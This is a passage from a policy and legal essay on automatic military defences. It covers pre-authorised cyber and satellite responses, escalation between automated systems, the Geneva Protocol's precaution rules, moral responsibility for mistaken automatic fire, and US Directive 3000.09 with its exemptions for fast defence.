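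Ghanem says systems that control physical equipment would need separate treatment because their actions often cannot be reversed. For example, restarting a pump's computer does not drain a tunnel that has already flooded.

Attackers can also study a pre-authorised response to find its limits. Jan Kallberg, a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argued in a 2020 article for C4ISRNET that pre-authorisation was the only practical way to keep up with fast attacks, and compared it with the Cold War response to intercontinental missiles. He recognised that planners write scenarios that reflect mistaken beliefs about which systems are secure, and that attackers can keep probing a network until they learn what does not trigger a response. Testing a missile defence this way would use up a missile each time and might start a war, while a cyber attacker can make thousands of attempts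 for almost nothing. The rules for an automatic cyber defence must therefore be changed often, which leaves political leaders less time to examine each version.

### A satellite that comes too close

The Space Review article *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* argues for settling who may authorise automatic action in orbit. It describes a hypothetical case in which another spacecraft closes in on an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up. The satellite has seconds to evade or defend itself, and the article claims that a "massive light-time delay" prevents anyone on the ground from deciding in time.

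The claim about delay is wrong for this orbit. A radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel 36,000 km, so a warning can reach the ground and a command can return in about a quarter of a second. People take much longer to study the approach and obtain approval. The article's point about jamming is stronger, because jamming can cut the link altogether.

The seconds are also unusual. The next table gives hypothetical closing times, which are simply distance divided by speed.

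| Threat | Distance | Closing speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite drifting closer in the same orbit | 100 km | 10 m/s | 2.8 hours |
| Satellite accelerating from close by | 10 km | 100 m/s | 100 s |
| Head-on approach in low orbit | 1,000 km | 14 km/s | 71 s |
| Laser or jammer already in range | Any | Speed of light | None |

When an opponent's satellite drifts slowly towards another satellite, there is time to call a minister. But the opponent may use those hours to bring its satellite within 10 km and then keep it there for weeks. By the time it accelerates, a decision on the ground may come too late.

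Automatic evasion might not save the satellite either. Suppose its thrusters add 0.01 metres per second to its speed every second. In 100 seconds it moves only about 50 metres, and the pursuer can adjust its course. The same burn an hour earlier would have moved it about 3.6 km. An early manoeuvre is therefore more effective than an automatic one at the last minute, and it leaves time for a human to authorise it.

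But moving early means acting while the other satellite's purpose is unclear. An approaching spacecraft may be inspecting, preparing to refuel another satellite, or positioning itself to attack. According to a forecast in The Space Review, refuelling and autonomous manoeuvres will move from demonstrations to operational missions by 2027. Harmless approaches should therefore become more common. As with airliners near a warship, a firing rule that suits today's traffic could produce more mistakes later.

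Moving one's own satellite away from a threatening spacecraft is the easiest response to pre-authorise. It uses fuel, may interrupt missile warning and could create a new collision risk, but it does not interfere with anyone else's property. Jamming the other spacecraft does, though the effect may end when the jamming stops. Destroying it is an irreversible attack on another state's satellite and may scatter debris through orbits that many countries use. Satellite operators could reasonably have standing authority to evade, but a strike needs a political decision about the particular threat.

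An article in The Space Review criticises the US Space Force's founding doctrine of April 2025 for defining orbital warfare without specifying who may authorise autonomous action. It asks who would be responsible if a vehicle such as True Anomaly's Jackal intercepted a hostile spacecraft by itself and caused a diplomatic crisis. It recommends writing the thresholds for autonomous action into doctrine, building limits into the hardware, and keeping a tamper-proof record that commanders can audit once they regain contact with the vehicle. The article also promotes its own framework for this, but the gap it identifies in the doctrine is still worth closing.

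A record of the automatic response would be useful after an evasion, but after a strike it may reach commanders only when the other state has already responded. Giving a satellite more freedom to act whenever it loses contact with the ground is also risky, because an enemy could trigger that freedom by jamming the link. A safer rule would allow a satellite that has lost contact only to move away or protect its sensors.

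### When two defences respond to each other

Suppose two countries, A and B, have automatic cyber defences. A's are set to disable any server that probes its missile-warning network, and B's are set to disable any machine that attacks its military servers.

1. Criminals hijack one of B's military servers and use it to probe A's missile-warning network.
2. A's system traces the probe to that server and disables it.
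3. B's system detects an attack from A and disables the machines responsible.
4. One of those machines also carried missile-warning data, so A's system registers a more serious attack and disables several of B's servers.
5. B's system responds again.

Both systems have followed their rules, and officers on both sides can truthfully say that they only responded. If each response takes two seconds, the systems make 30 responses in a minute. Deeks warns that a third state could start such an exchange deliberately. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* includes such "flash wars" among the risks that analysts associate with military AI.

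Whether the exchange dies out depends on how many further responses each response sets off. If that number averages g, and g is below 1, the expected length of the chain is

1 / (1 − g).

Suppose country A responds automatically to a probe in a way that harms country B, and B's system responds automatically to any loss. If each response triggers g more on average, the chain averages two responses when g is 0.5 and ten when g is 0.9. If g is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until someone intervenes or one side runs out of targets. Either country could end it alone by limiting the number of responses its system can make without human approval. If A only blocked the probe, B would lose nothing and its system would not respond.

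Researchers whom Deeks cites have found little escalation in cyberspace so far, perhaps because a state that wants to retaliate often lacks a suitable tool or a known weakness to exploit. Deeks thinks autonomous systems could make escalation more likely by finding weaknesses faster.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame by the research organisation RAND in which human players managed a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, and chose how much autonomy to give those systems. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

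The finding about resolve matters for anyone who switches a defence to automatic, because an opponent may read the change as a threat. But an opponent cannot easily see a software setting and may not believe an announcement about it. RAND called the work exploratory. A single game shows that inadvertent escalation can happen under its designers' assumptions about the machines, but not how likely it is in a real crisis.

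Later RAND research for the US Air Force found that individual technologies typically enable a failure of deterrence but are not its main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies aggravate older sources of conflict. On this view, automatic defences would be most dangerous between countries that already expect an attack.

Some people argue that reliable automatic defence makes war less likely, because a country that can survive a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. Let q be the probability that an opponent is about to attack, D the extra damage from letting the opponent strike first, and K the cost of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. By the same reasoning as for the earlier firing threshold, striking first looks worthwhile when

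q > K / (K + D).

If K and D are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A defence that prevents 90% of D raises it to about 0.91, so leaders would have to be far more certain before they attacked. But the same defence may also stop the opponent's retaliation, which reduces K. If it cuts K by 90% as well, the threshold returns to 0.5. It could fall below 0.5, because stopping the weakened retaliation of a country that has just been attacked is easier than stopping a full surprise attack.

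The argument that automatic responses are stabilising is strongest for defences that protect a country's ability to respond, such as those that keep its warning satellites and command networks running. It is much weaker for automatic retaliation in cyberspace, which often requires access to the opponent's networks beforehand. An opponent who discovers that access cannot tell whether it is meant for defence or for a first strike.

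Automation may also make a war harder to stop. CNAS (2021) warned that people might lose control of escalation and have great difficulty ending the fighting if combat outpaces them. In the example above, the two governments could agree on a ceasefire and still have to make sure both systems had received the order.

### Whether legislatures keep a say

Deeks argues that autonomous cyber tools could weaken democratic control over decisions that lead to war. Legislators may not know that a tool exists, or may not understand its risks. Once a government deploys a tool that can reach outside its own network, nobody can consult the legislature about a particular response. Oversight afterwards is also difficult, because the software may be hard to interpret and journalists have no battlefield to visit.

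She also expects power to shift within governments, from diplomats and lawyers towards the military and its programmers. Congress is due a report within 48 hours, but two systems that respond to each other every two seconds could make 86,400 responses in that time.

The best reply is in Deeks's own article. An automatic system needs its rules before it operates, so officials who would not be consulted during an attack have months to influence them. In the United States, lawyers from outside the military normally take no part in reviewing weapons or advising commanders in battle, but they could help write the rules for an autonomous cyber tool. A legislature could specify which opponents the tool may act against, require its effects to be reversible, and set a point at which it must stop and seek human approval. Civilians might then have more influence over the tool than they have over an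 officer acting under delegated authority.

This reply depends on legislators seeing the rules. Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, according to MeriTalk. Representative Jim Langevin, who had worried about it, said after reading it that he was more confident the necessary checks were in place. His response suggests that legislators can judge such rules once they see them, but by then these rules had been in force for well over a year.

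Legislators can decide, without understanding the code, whether a system may disable a server in a country that has not attacked anyone. They could also ask to watch the tests, as Deeks suggests, and see whether the system acts only within its own network. It is harder for them to keep up with a defence whose rules change every week because attackers keep learning them. A legislature could deal with this by setting outer limits in law and letting operators change the rules only within those limits.

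## Who answers for the result, in law and in morals

When an automatic defence kills the wrong people, a court may hold the state responsible, convict an individual of a crime, or punish a commander for failing to control subordinates. The criminal charges depend on what a particular person knew, which is hard to establish for a shot that nobody approved.

### Defensive fire counts as attack

The law of armed conflict governs how armed forces fight, whoever started the fighting. Many of its rules on protecting civilians come from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A ship that shoots at an incoming missile is therefore attacking in the legal sense, and its navy must follow the rules on attacks even when the shot is defensive. The UN tribunal for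 the former Yugoslavia read the definition this way in the Kordić case of 2001, and held that who used force first was irrelevant to whether an attack on civilians was unlawful (the Case Matrix Network, a legal resource, reproduces the passage).

The definition is still open to interpretation. Jamming a drone's signal is hardly violence, but it may make the drone crash on someone. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that lawyers should look beyond Article 49, because other branches of the law also use the word "attack".

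Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The wording covers planners as well as the person who gives the order, so an officer who enters a 500-knot limit has arguably helped to plan every attack that follows from it.

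These rules protect an airliner less fully than they protect a town. Article 49 applies them to warfare that may affect civilians on land, so they apply in full if wreckage could fall on a town. For passengers in the air over the sea, a separate paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, treats this as a different standard from "all feasible" precautions, and many lawyers consider it slightly weaker. Quéguiner, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, thinks that customary law, which binds states through their general practice, adds more detailed duties at sea and in the air (*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, 2006).

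Some states with automatic defences, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the treaty. At a roundtable at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker from the Israeli military, giving a personal view, said that customary law requires such states to take certain precautions, but that states disagree about the exact scope of these precautions.

The law does not require certainty about a target, but Quéguiner writes that an attacker in doubt must first get more information, and that an attack on mere suspicion is unlawful. The sample firing rule described earlier accepts an "Unknown" track as a target, so it can be lawful only if its other conditions, such as speed, course and a failed friend-or-foe check, together amount to more than suspicion. They may well do so in closed airspace, but probably do not near an air route.

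### Who can call off the attack

Under a separate part of Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The text does not specify who must do this. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces, and concludes that instructions issued before an attack can never be final. In his example, a tank driver with orders to destroy a bridge sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it, and must at least pause and ask for confirmation.

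A supervisor with an 11-second veto window can rarely do the same. Software might do it instead, since engineers can program an interceptor to abort if the target climbs, slows down or starts sending an airliner's signal. Some military lawyers argue that the treaty requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to do it. The argument's weakness is that software checks only for reasons somebody thought of beforehand, whereas the tank driver needed no rule about refugees under bridges.

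Whether a person has time to suspend an attack also depends on what counts as one attack. If each shot is a separate attack, nobody can suspend it. If the attack is the whole period in automatic mode, it may last for weeks, and anyone who can switch the system off can fulfil the duty to suspend it when airliners return. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, a philosophical defence of some autonomous weapons, notes that an attack in law can be a larger effort than a single strike. But the Red Cross's commentary, as summarised by the Case Matrix Network, describes an attack as a specific operation limited in time and place. Ten minutes of automatic fire off one stretch of coast fits that description much better than a defence that stays on for two months.

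A navy might prefer to treat a long watch as one attack, because it could then verify the conditions once, at the start. But the duty to suspend the attack would continue for the whole watch, so the navy would have to assign someone to notice changes.

The phrase "becomes apparent" could give an armed force a reason not to look, but the duty to verify targets prevents most of this. According to Quéguiner, attackers must update their information if time has passed since they planned the attack. He accepts that targets that appear suddenly require faster analysis using predetermined criteria, but says the procedure must still allow for practical precautions. If nobody can stop the shot, nearly all the precautions have to come before it. If planners cannot make those precautions good enough, the lawful choice is to leave automatic mode off.

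### What has to be proved

The table sets out the three forms of legal responsibility.

| Form | Who answers | What has to be proved | Knowledge or intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international duty | Usually not required |
| Individual criminal responsibility | A person | The person committed, ordered or assisted a war crime | Intent and knowledge; some courts accept recklessness |
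| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates broke the law and the superior failed to act | The superior knew, or had information that should have been enough |

Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whichever officer was at fault, and may have to pay compensation. An automatic shot is easy to attribute to the state because its own crew switched the system on. It is harder to prove that the state broke a rule, because the duty is to take precautions, and a state that took all reasonable ones may not have broken it even if it hit an airliner. A state can also pay without admitting that it broke a rule, as the United States did in 1996 over Iran Air Flight 655.

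A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Article 85 makes it a grave breach to target civilians "wilfully". The Yugoslavia tribunal held that this includes recklessness, meaning conscious acceptance of a serious risk, but excludes negligence. Lawyers usually read the International Criminal Court's statute to require more than recklessness. The accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile does not intend to attack civilians. Even a careless mistake is therefore seldom a war crime, although national military law may punish it.

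A known error rate complicates the question of who is responsible. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, discuss press reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used computer-generated target lists while knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. The Israeli military disputes the reports. Amoroso and colleagues argue that if the reports are true, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of hitting people who were not lawful targets, and both the state and individuals could be responsible.

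The same reasoning can be tried on an automatic defence. If the chance of a mistaken shot is f on each occasion, the chance of at least one in n occasions is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the chance of a mistaken shot, f, were 1 in 10,000 per ship per day, one captain would face a 0.6% chance of at least one over 60 days. For 100 ships over a year, the chance would be about 97%. A minister who approves automatic mode for the whole fleet can therefore be nearly certain that at least one ship will fire on something harmless, although no captain expects it to be their own.

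A court probably would not treat the minister's knowledge as intent. A war crime concerns a particular attack, and governments approve many things, such as roads, knowing that some people will die. But the comparison with roads becomes less convincing as the error rate rises, and it does not excuse an error rate of one in ten.

Command responsibility fits automatic weapons poorly. Under Article 86, superiors answer for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have enabled them to foresee it, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent it. A gun is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the crew made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that the captain failed to prevent. However, Article 86 covers disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility, so a captain might still answer for a subordinate who neglected to take precautions. The International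 Criminal Court's statute makes civilian superiors harder to convict, because they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

Armed forces have not always told their officers how their decisions will be judged legally. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve an AI-recommended strike, with 30 of those seconds for the legal adviser. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done, but according to the article, published Australian doctrine does not explain how that test applies to such a recommendation. A captain who orders automatic mode has more time, but has to judge targets that have not yet appeared.

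### Whether a standing permission can justify resorting to force

A different body of law governs when a state may use force at all. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, with an exception for self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The response must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would work, and proportionate, meaning no greater than the defence requires. Proportionality under Article 57 instead means weighing civilian harm against military advantage. During a war, the Charter's limits on self-defence seldom prevent a state from firing at an enemy missile. They matter more in a crisis, when an automatic response may be the first use of force.

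Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, were among the first lawyers to examine how machine learning would affect states' decisions to use force. They open by warning that "one bad algorithm" could put a country at war, and recommend that states take precautions as they begin to use it. In a summary for the website Lawfare, Deeks leaves open whether AI will make these decisions better or worse.

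*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of 13 newer articles on the subject. It distinguishes software that advises leaders from automated self-defence, which in some situations could in effect start the conflict. Its examples are automatic responses to cyber attacks and encounters between uncrewed vehicles under water or in the air. Erskine and Miller stress that this could happen with existing technology.

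A standing permission can meet the legal conditions if its terms guarantee that those conditions hold whenever the system fires. This is realistic for interception. If the object really is a missile about to hit the ship, then an attack is under way, negotiation cannot stop it, and destroying the missile is close to the least force that will work.

Counterattacks are much harder to permit in advance. Someone has to decide who attacked, whether the attack was serious enough to justify force, whether another is coming, and how much force would prevent it. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, although the United States does not accept that limit. Planners can cap the size of a response, but they cannot know months beforehand whether diplomacy could prevent a second attack.

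A state acts in putative self-defence when it uses force because it honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Amoroso and colleagues note that legal scholars have not settled whether such a mistake can justify the use of force. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice treated necessity as a strict and objective test, which suggests that an honest mistake would not justify it.

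If honest mistakes count, a court would have to decide whose belief matters. Software has no beliefs, so the relevant belief would probably be that of the people who wrote the rules or switched the system on. Their belief might have been reasonable at the time but become unreasonable a couple of months later. Amoroso and colleagues also argue, writing about nuclear warning, that the time people need to check an AI system's output may cancel out the time the system saves. They see that check as a way to meet the legal conditions, but an automatic response omits it.

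### The responsibility gap

Moral responsibility does not depend on a treaty, but some philosophers think that nobody is morally responsible for what autonomous machines do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Once a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to do either, which creates what he called a responsibility gap.

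Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He argued that a programmer who warned the army about a weapon's limits is not to blame for its choices, that a commander cannot fairly answer for choices outside their control, and that the machine cannot be meaningfully punished. He concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

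Neither argument has much force against a gun with a fixed speed limit, since anyone can foresee that it will fire on an object that exceeds the limit. Both are stronger when a system has learned components. But people who know that a system is unpredictable and still choose to use it are responsible for taking that risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal version of this point about commercial AI agents. In negligence law, a person has to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it comes about. An engineer could certainly have predicted that the system might mistake one aircraft for another, even without predicting this particular airliner.

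Sparrow's defenders can reply that this leaves too little blame for the harm, because taking a small risk is a minor wrong compared with 150 deaths. That seems correct, but it is equally true when a tired human operator makes the mistake, and some deaths in war are not anyone's crime, whether or not a computer was involved.

Wood argues that people can control a weapon even when nobody can intervene after launch. He compares it to a thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. If the owner forgets that a visitor with a medical condition is coming and the visitor falls ill in the cold, the owner still had control of the thermostat and is responsible for the failure. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and holds that control over the policy loop is what matters. A weapon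 that cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer may be acceptable where there are no bulldozers, but the person who sends it has to know whether any bulldozers are there.

Wood assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning during use. He therefore does not really answer Matthias, whose argument is strongest for those weapons. The exclusion matters little for most current defences, because armed forces normally freeze the software before they field it.

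A more serious problem with the thermostat example is that the person who sets the temperature also knows about the visitor. On a warship, staff planners may choose the setting, someone in another office knows about the air traffic, and the captain switches the system on. Possibly none of them knows enough to see the danger. This kind of gap comes from how armed forces divide the work, and it would exist even if the gun contained no computer.

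### Judgement exercised beforehand

Wood's argument has predecessors in Dutch policy work. In 2015 two advisory councils to the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, argued that people keep meaningful control if they are in the "wider loop", meaning that they choose the targets, the weapon, the place and the time, and decide to activate the system. On that view the commander who activates it is responsible, and there is no gap in responsibility. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher, made the related argument in 2019 that control over force has long been spread across a targeting process in which many people take part before anyone fires.

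Both accounts describe military practice well but are less helpful on how much each person in the wider loop should answer for. Quéguiner holds that there are as many levels of liability as links in the chain. Intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and those who decide answer for using good information badly. This view does not cover the case in which everyone in the chain did their own job adequately but nobody had the job of connecting their work.

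Burak Oktenli defends early judgement in *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 essay published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He compares two American operations against Iran. In June 2025, seven bombers struck nuclear sites after planners had spent years matching weapons to targets. In the campaign that began in February 2026, American forces used AI tools and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the first day, a missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people. Preliminary findings suggest the targeting data was about nine years old and dated from when the building was part of a military compound.

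Oktenli concludes that people should exercise judgement before an operation, when they have time. He wants every system to have an "inspectable point" at which someone with authority made the decision and confirmed the data. He concedes that a few bunkers that analysts have watched for years are an easier problem, and that planners cannot script most operations.

The comparison supports his second recommendation more than his first. The outdated entry for the school was also a judgement made in advance, and it became dangerous because nobody had to check it again. The bombing of the nuclear sites was also a scripted attack on known buildings. An automatic defence has only a description of its target, so a duty to check shortly before use that the data still holds matters more than long deliberation at the start.

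### Advance directives for weapons

In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt proposes recording this early judgement in an "advance control directive", which would authorise what a system may do when events move too fast for people. She compares it to an advance care directive, in which patients write down what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

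Before signing, decision-makers would work with the system in development, simulations and exercises. The simulations would slow down fast engagements so people could think through each step. Devitt wants the signatories to meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility: they decide freely, know what they are deciding, are capable of deciding, and can reasonably foresee the consequences. She offers a method and leaves others to set the limits for each weapon.

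The slow simulation is the most useful part of the proposal. A minister will understand more from watching an airliner approach a simulated ship over ten minutes, and seeing the system label it a missile, than from reading a list of settings.

The comparison with medical care directives fails on consent. A care directive gets its moral authority from respect for a patient's choices about their own body. The officials who sign a control directive decide what may happen to other people, including passengers who have never heard of the directive, so its authority has to come from elsewhere, such as the state's right to defend itself and the precautions that the signatories took.

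Doctors read a patient's written refusal of treatment before they follow it, and in England they can set it aside if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the patient did not anticipate and which would have changed the decision. No one makes that check before an automatic defence responds, so its authorisation needs a substitute for the check, such as an expiry date or a condition that turns automatic mode off.

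A hospital's standing order is probably a closer parallel. A senior doctor writes criteria, and nurses may give a drug to any patient who meets them. The patients did not write the order, and the doctor remains answerable for the criteria. The planner is in roughly the same position as the doctor, except that a nurse can still notice that something is wrong.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

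In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers. She called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Amoroso and colleagues describe a related pressure on operators, who expect personal blame if they override a recommendation and the override goes wrong, but expect to be able to blame the machine if they accept it. Elish's work suggests that operators may be blamed even when they accept the recommendation. Even if they are wrong about who will be blamed, their expectation gives them a reason to accept it.

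Erskine and Miller worry that if users imagine a machine can bear responsibility, political and military leaders may find themselves "off the moral hook". Blame can thus fall on the operator or the machine, and either way the people who wrote and approved the rules escape it.

The captain of Gettysburg lost his command, but he was not necessarily a scapegoat, because investigators found that he had information that pointed to a better decision. A fair test of blame is whether the person could have discovered the mistake with the information and time available. A supervisor who sees only the label "missile" for 11 seconds probably could not, but a captain who had two days to read a notice about air traffic perhaps could.

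### An airliner in reopened airspace

An invented case shows how these forms of responsibility fit together. A frigate belongs to a country that has joined the Protocol and is at war. On 1 March a neutral coastal state closes its airspace. Staff planners then write a rule that lets the frigate fire automatically on unidentified objects approaching at more than 400 knots and below 20,000 feet. An annex records the assumption that there is no civilian traffic. A legal adviser clears the rules, and the defence minister signs a permission for 60 days. The supplier's classifier has passed its tests.

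On 20 March the coastal state reopens an air route and publishes a notice to airlines. The notice reaches the frigate among several hundred routine messages. On 22 March, after an intelligence warning of a missile attack, the captain orders automatic mode. That night an airliner descends towards the coast at 420 knots. The classifier labels it a missile, and the supervisor sees no reason to doubt the label. The frigate shoots it down, killing 150 people.

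The table gives the likely position of each participant, depending on what that participant knew. National laws vary, so the criminal entries are approximate.

| | Did not know that airliners had returned | Knew, and did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Answers for a rule without an expiry condition; discipline possible | Reckless; prosecution possible |
| Legal adviser | Answers for incomplete advice | Answers for failing to warn; prosecution only for helping with a crime |
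| Captain | Depends on whether a reasonable captain would have known | Reckless; prosecution possible |
| Minister | Answers politically for the approval process | Answers for leaving the permission in force; prosecution possible but unlikely |
| Supplier | Answers for weaknesses that tests should have revealed | Answers for failing to warn the navy, if it knew of the risk |
| State | Probably owes compensation | Owes compensation |

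The planner's assumption was correct on 1 March, but the planner was at fault for treating a temporary closure as permanent. Governments usually reopen closed airspace, so a careful planner would have made the rule lapse on reopening and named someone to watch for it.

Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but advisers do not make the decision. If the adviser read the annex and never asked how the ship would learn of a reopening, the advice was poor. If the staff sent the rules without the annex, the adviser had little chance to find the problem, and the staff are responsible for that.

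The captain was the last person who could have prevented the deaths. The duty to update information applied to the captain's order, and the notice was on board. But the crew expected an attack within hours, and nobody had told the captain that the settings depended on closed airspace. Knowing this would have given the captain an obvious reason to look for such a notice. Without that knowledge, the case against the captain is fairly weak, though an inquiry might well start with it.

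The supplier's share of the blame depends largely on what it told the navy. If it trained the classifier on recordings with almost no airliners and didn't disclose this, it bears much more of the blame than if the navy had knowingly taken the risk. Its legal risk may be small in either case. In 1992 an American appeals court threw out claims by families of the victims of Iran Air Flight 655 against both the government and companies that helped build Aegis.

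The state cannot use confusion among its officials as an excuse. Reading notices to airlines takes little effort, so the navy probably failed to take all reasonable precautions, whichever office should have read them. The passengers' governments could also invoke the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

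### If the minister was never told

Suppose the minister was told in a two-page brief that the system would engage missiles that threatened the ship. The assumption about airspace was only in the annex, which stayed with the staff.

A criminal case against the minister would then almost certainly fail, because the minister neither knew of a danger to airliners nor ignored a clear warning. Article 83 requires civilian authorities who take on responsibilities under the Protocol to be fully acquainted with its text, but no article requires them to know a weapon's settings.

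Morally, ignorance is a good excuse only if the minister could not reasonably have avoided it. A minister needs no expertise to ask what would have to be true for the system to be safe, or what would happen if airliners came back. Failing to ask such questions before signing a 60-day permission to fire automatically gives the minister some of the blame, though much less falls on a minister who asked and received a false or evasive answer.

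The rest of the blame falls on whoever shortened the brief. An official who left the assumption out to save space made a serious error of judgement, while one who did so because it might have delayed the signature took a political decision that belonged to the minister.

If the brief had stated the assumption, the minister would have become responsible for it on signing, and would have to explain why the permission ran for 60 days with no requirement to check the airspace. The planner would still answer for the rule, but could fairly say that the risk had been put to the person entitled to accept it.

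None of this changes what the state owes the victims' families, but it may mean that no one both understood the risk and had the authority to accept it. If the minister and the captain were both unaware of the assumption, the planner was the only one of the three who knew what made automatic fire safe, and the planner had no authority to release force.

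## Rules on human control and proposals to change them

Few written rules require a person to approve each shot by an automatic defence. American and British policies make allowances for attacks too fast for a human to answer. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing binding limits.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The latest public text took effect in January 2023, but copies of the 2012 edition, which differs on several points, still circulate.

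Under the directive, a weapon's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Nobody has officially defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 because, they said, the right level changes with the environment. The requirement applies to the use of force in general, not to each shot, so a captain can satisfy it by deciding to switch a gun to automatic.

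A system must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. This rule limits each engagement but not how long the authorisation to engage lasts, so a gun that destroys a missile in four seconds complies whether the captain switched it on ten minutes or two months ago.

A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" for it instead of a single target. According to Just Security, it is unclear how narrow such a group has to be, but the directive's glossary excludes a general class of targets and even a particular model of aircraft. "Any fast object closing on the ship" is a general class, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon.

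Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, each involving three officials. The under secretary for policy, a civilian appointed by the president, takes part in both. Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they check that somebody will watch for changes in the surroundings that could make the system fail, which nobody was doing on the frigate in the previous section.

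### The exemption for fast defence

Supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from the senior reviews, but they still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. The table shows how the exemption has changed since the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive.

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What the system may defend | Crewed bases and platforms | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations |
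| Where the weapon may be | At the base or on the platform | Also elsewhere on a network |
| What it may target | Anything except people | Equipment |
| Whether an urgent waiver may drop the legal review | No | The waiver clause no longer forbids it |

The last change may matter little, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text still requires legal reviews.

Limiting targets to equipment keeps an automatic gun from selecting a soldier, but it does not protect people inside equipment such as an aircraft. The limit would not have saved the crew of the British Tornado.

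The supervision requirement is odd because the rule covers attacks that leave no time to supervise. By definition, the operator of a supervised system must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who cannot veto the first shot may still be able to stop later ones. That might be enough for a gun that hits another warship with a few rounds, as Jarrett's did, but not for a missile fired at an airliner. The same system could therefore meet the definition in empty waters but not near an air route. In practice, officials probably check only that the override works, since the definition concerns how engineers designed the system.

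The words "local defense" are the most useful limit. A ship's gun clearly qualifies, but an orbiting interceptor that protects a continent is not local in any ordinary sense. If Golden Dome has a fully automated setting, it would therefore probably need the senior review. Someone might argue that it provides "networked defense" of American bases, which the 2023 text allows even when the weapon is elsewhere, but that would require a very broad reading of "local".

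The addition of uncrewed vessels is harder to justify. The clause that covers them mentions neither local defence nor time-critical attacks, and a delayed response would not kill anyone on board. The addition could also become more important. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

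Systems that jam or otherwise disrupt equipment without lethal or physical force are also exempt from the review, even without a human supervisor. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so limits on an automatic counterattack against a foreign server would have to come from elsewhere, such as Ghanem's reversible action envelopes.

For the fastest defences, the directive leaves the design to planners and commanders, and the under secretary for policy does not have to review it. The review takes place months or years before an attack, so lack of time is a poor reason for the exemption. A better reason is that armed forces have used these weapons for decades against a narrow range of targets. That argument is sound for Phalanx but weaker for a new system with a learned classifier, which can qualify on the same terms.

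### The order to rewrite it

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for yearly reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

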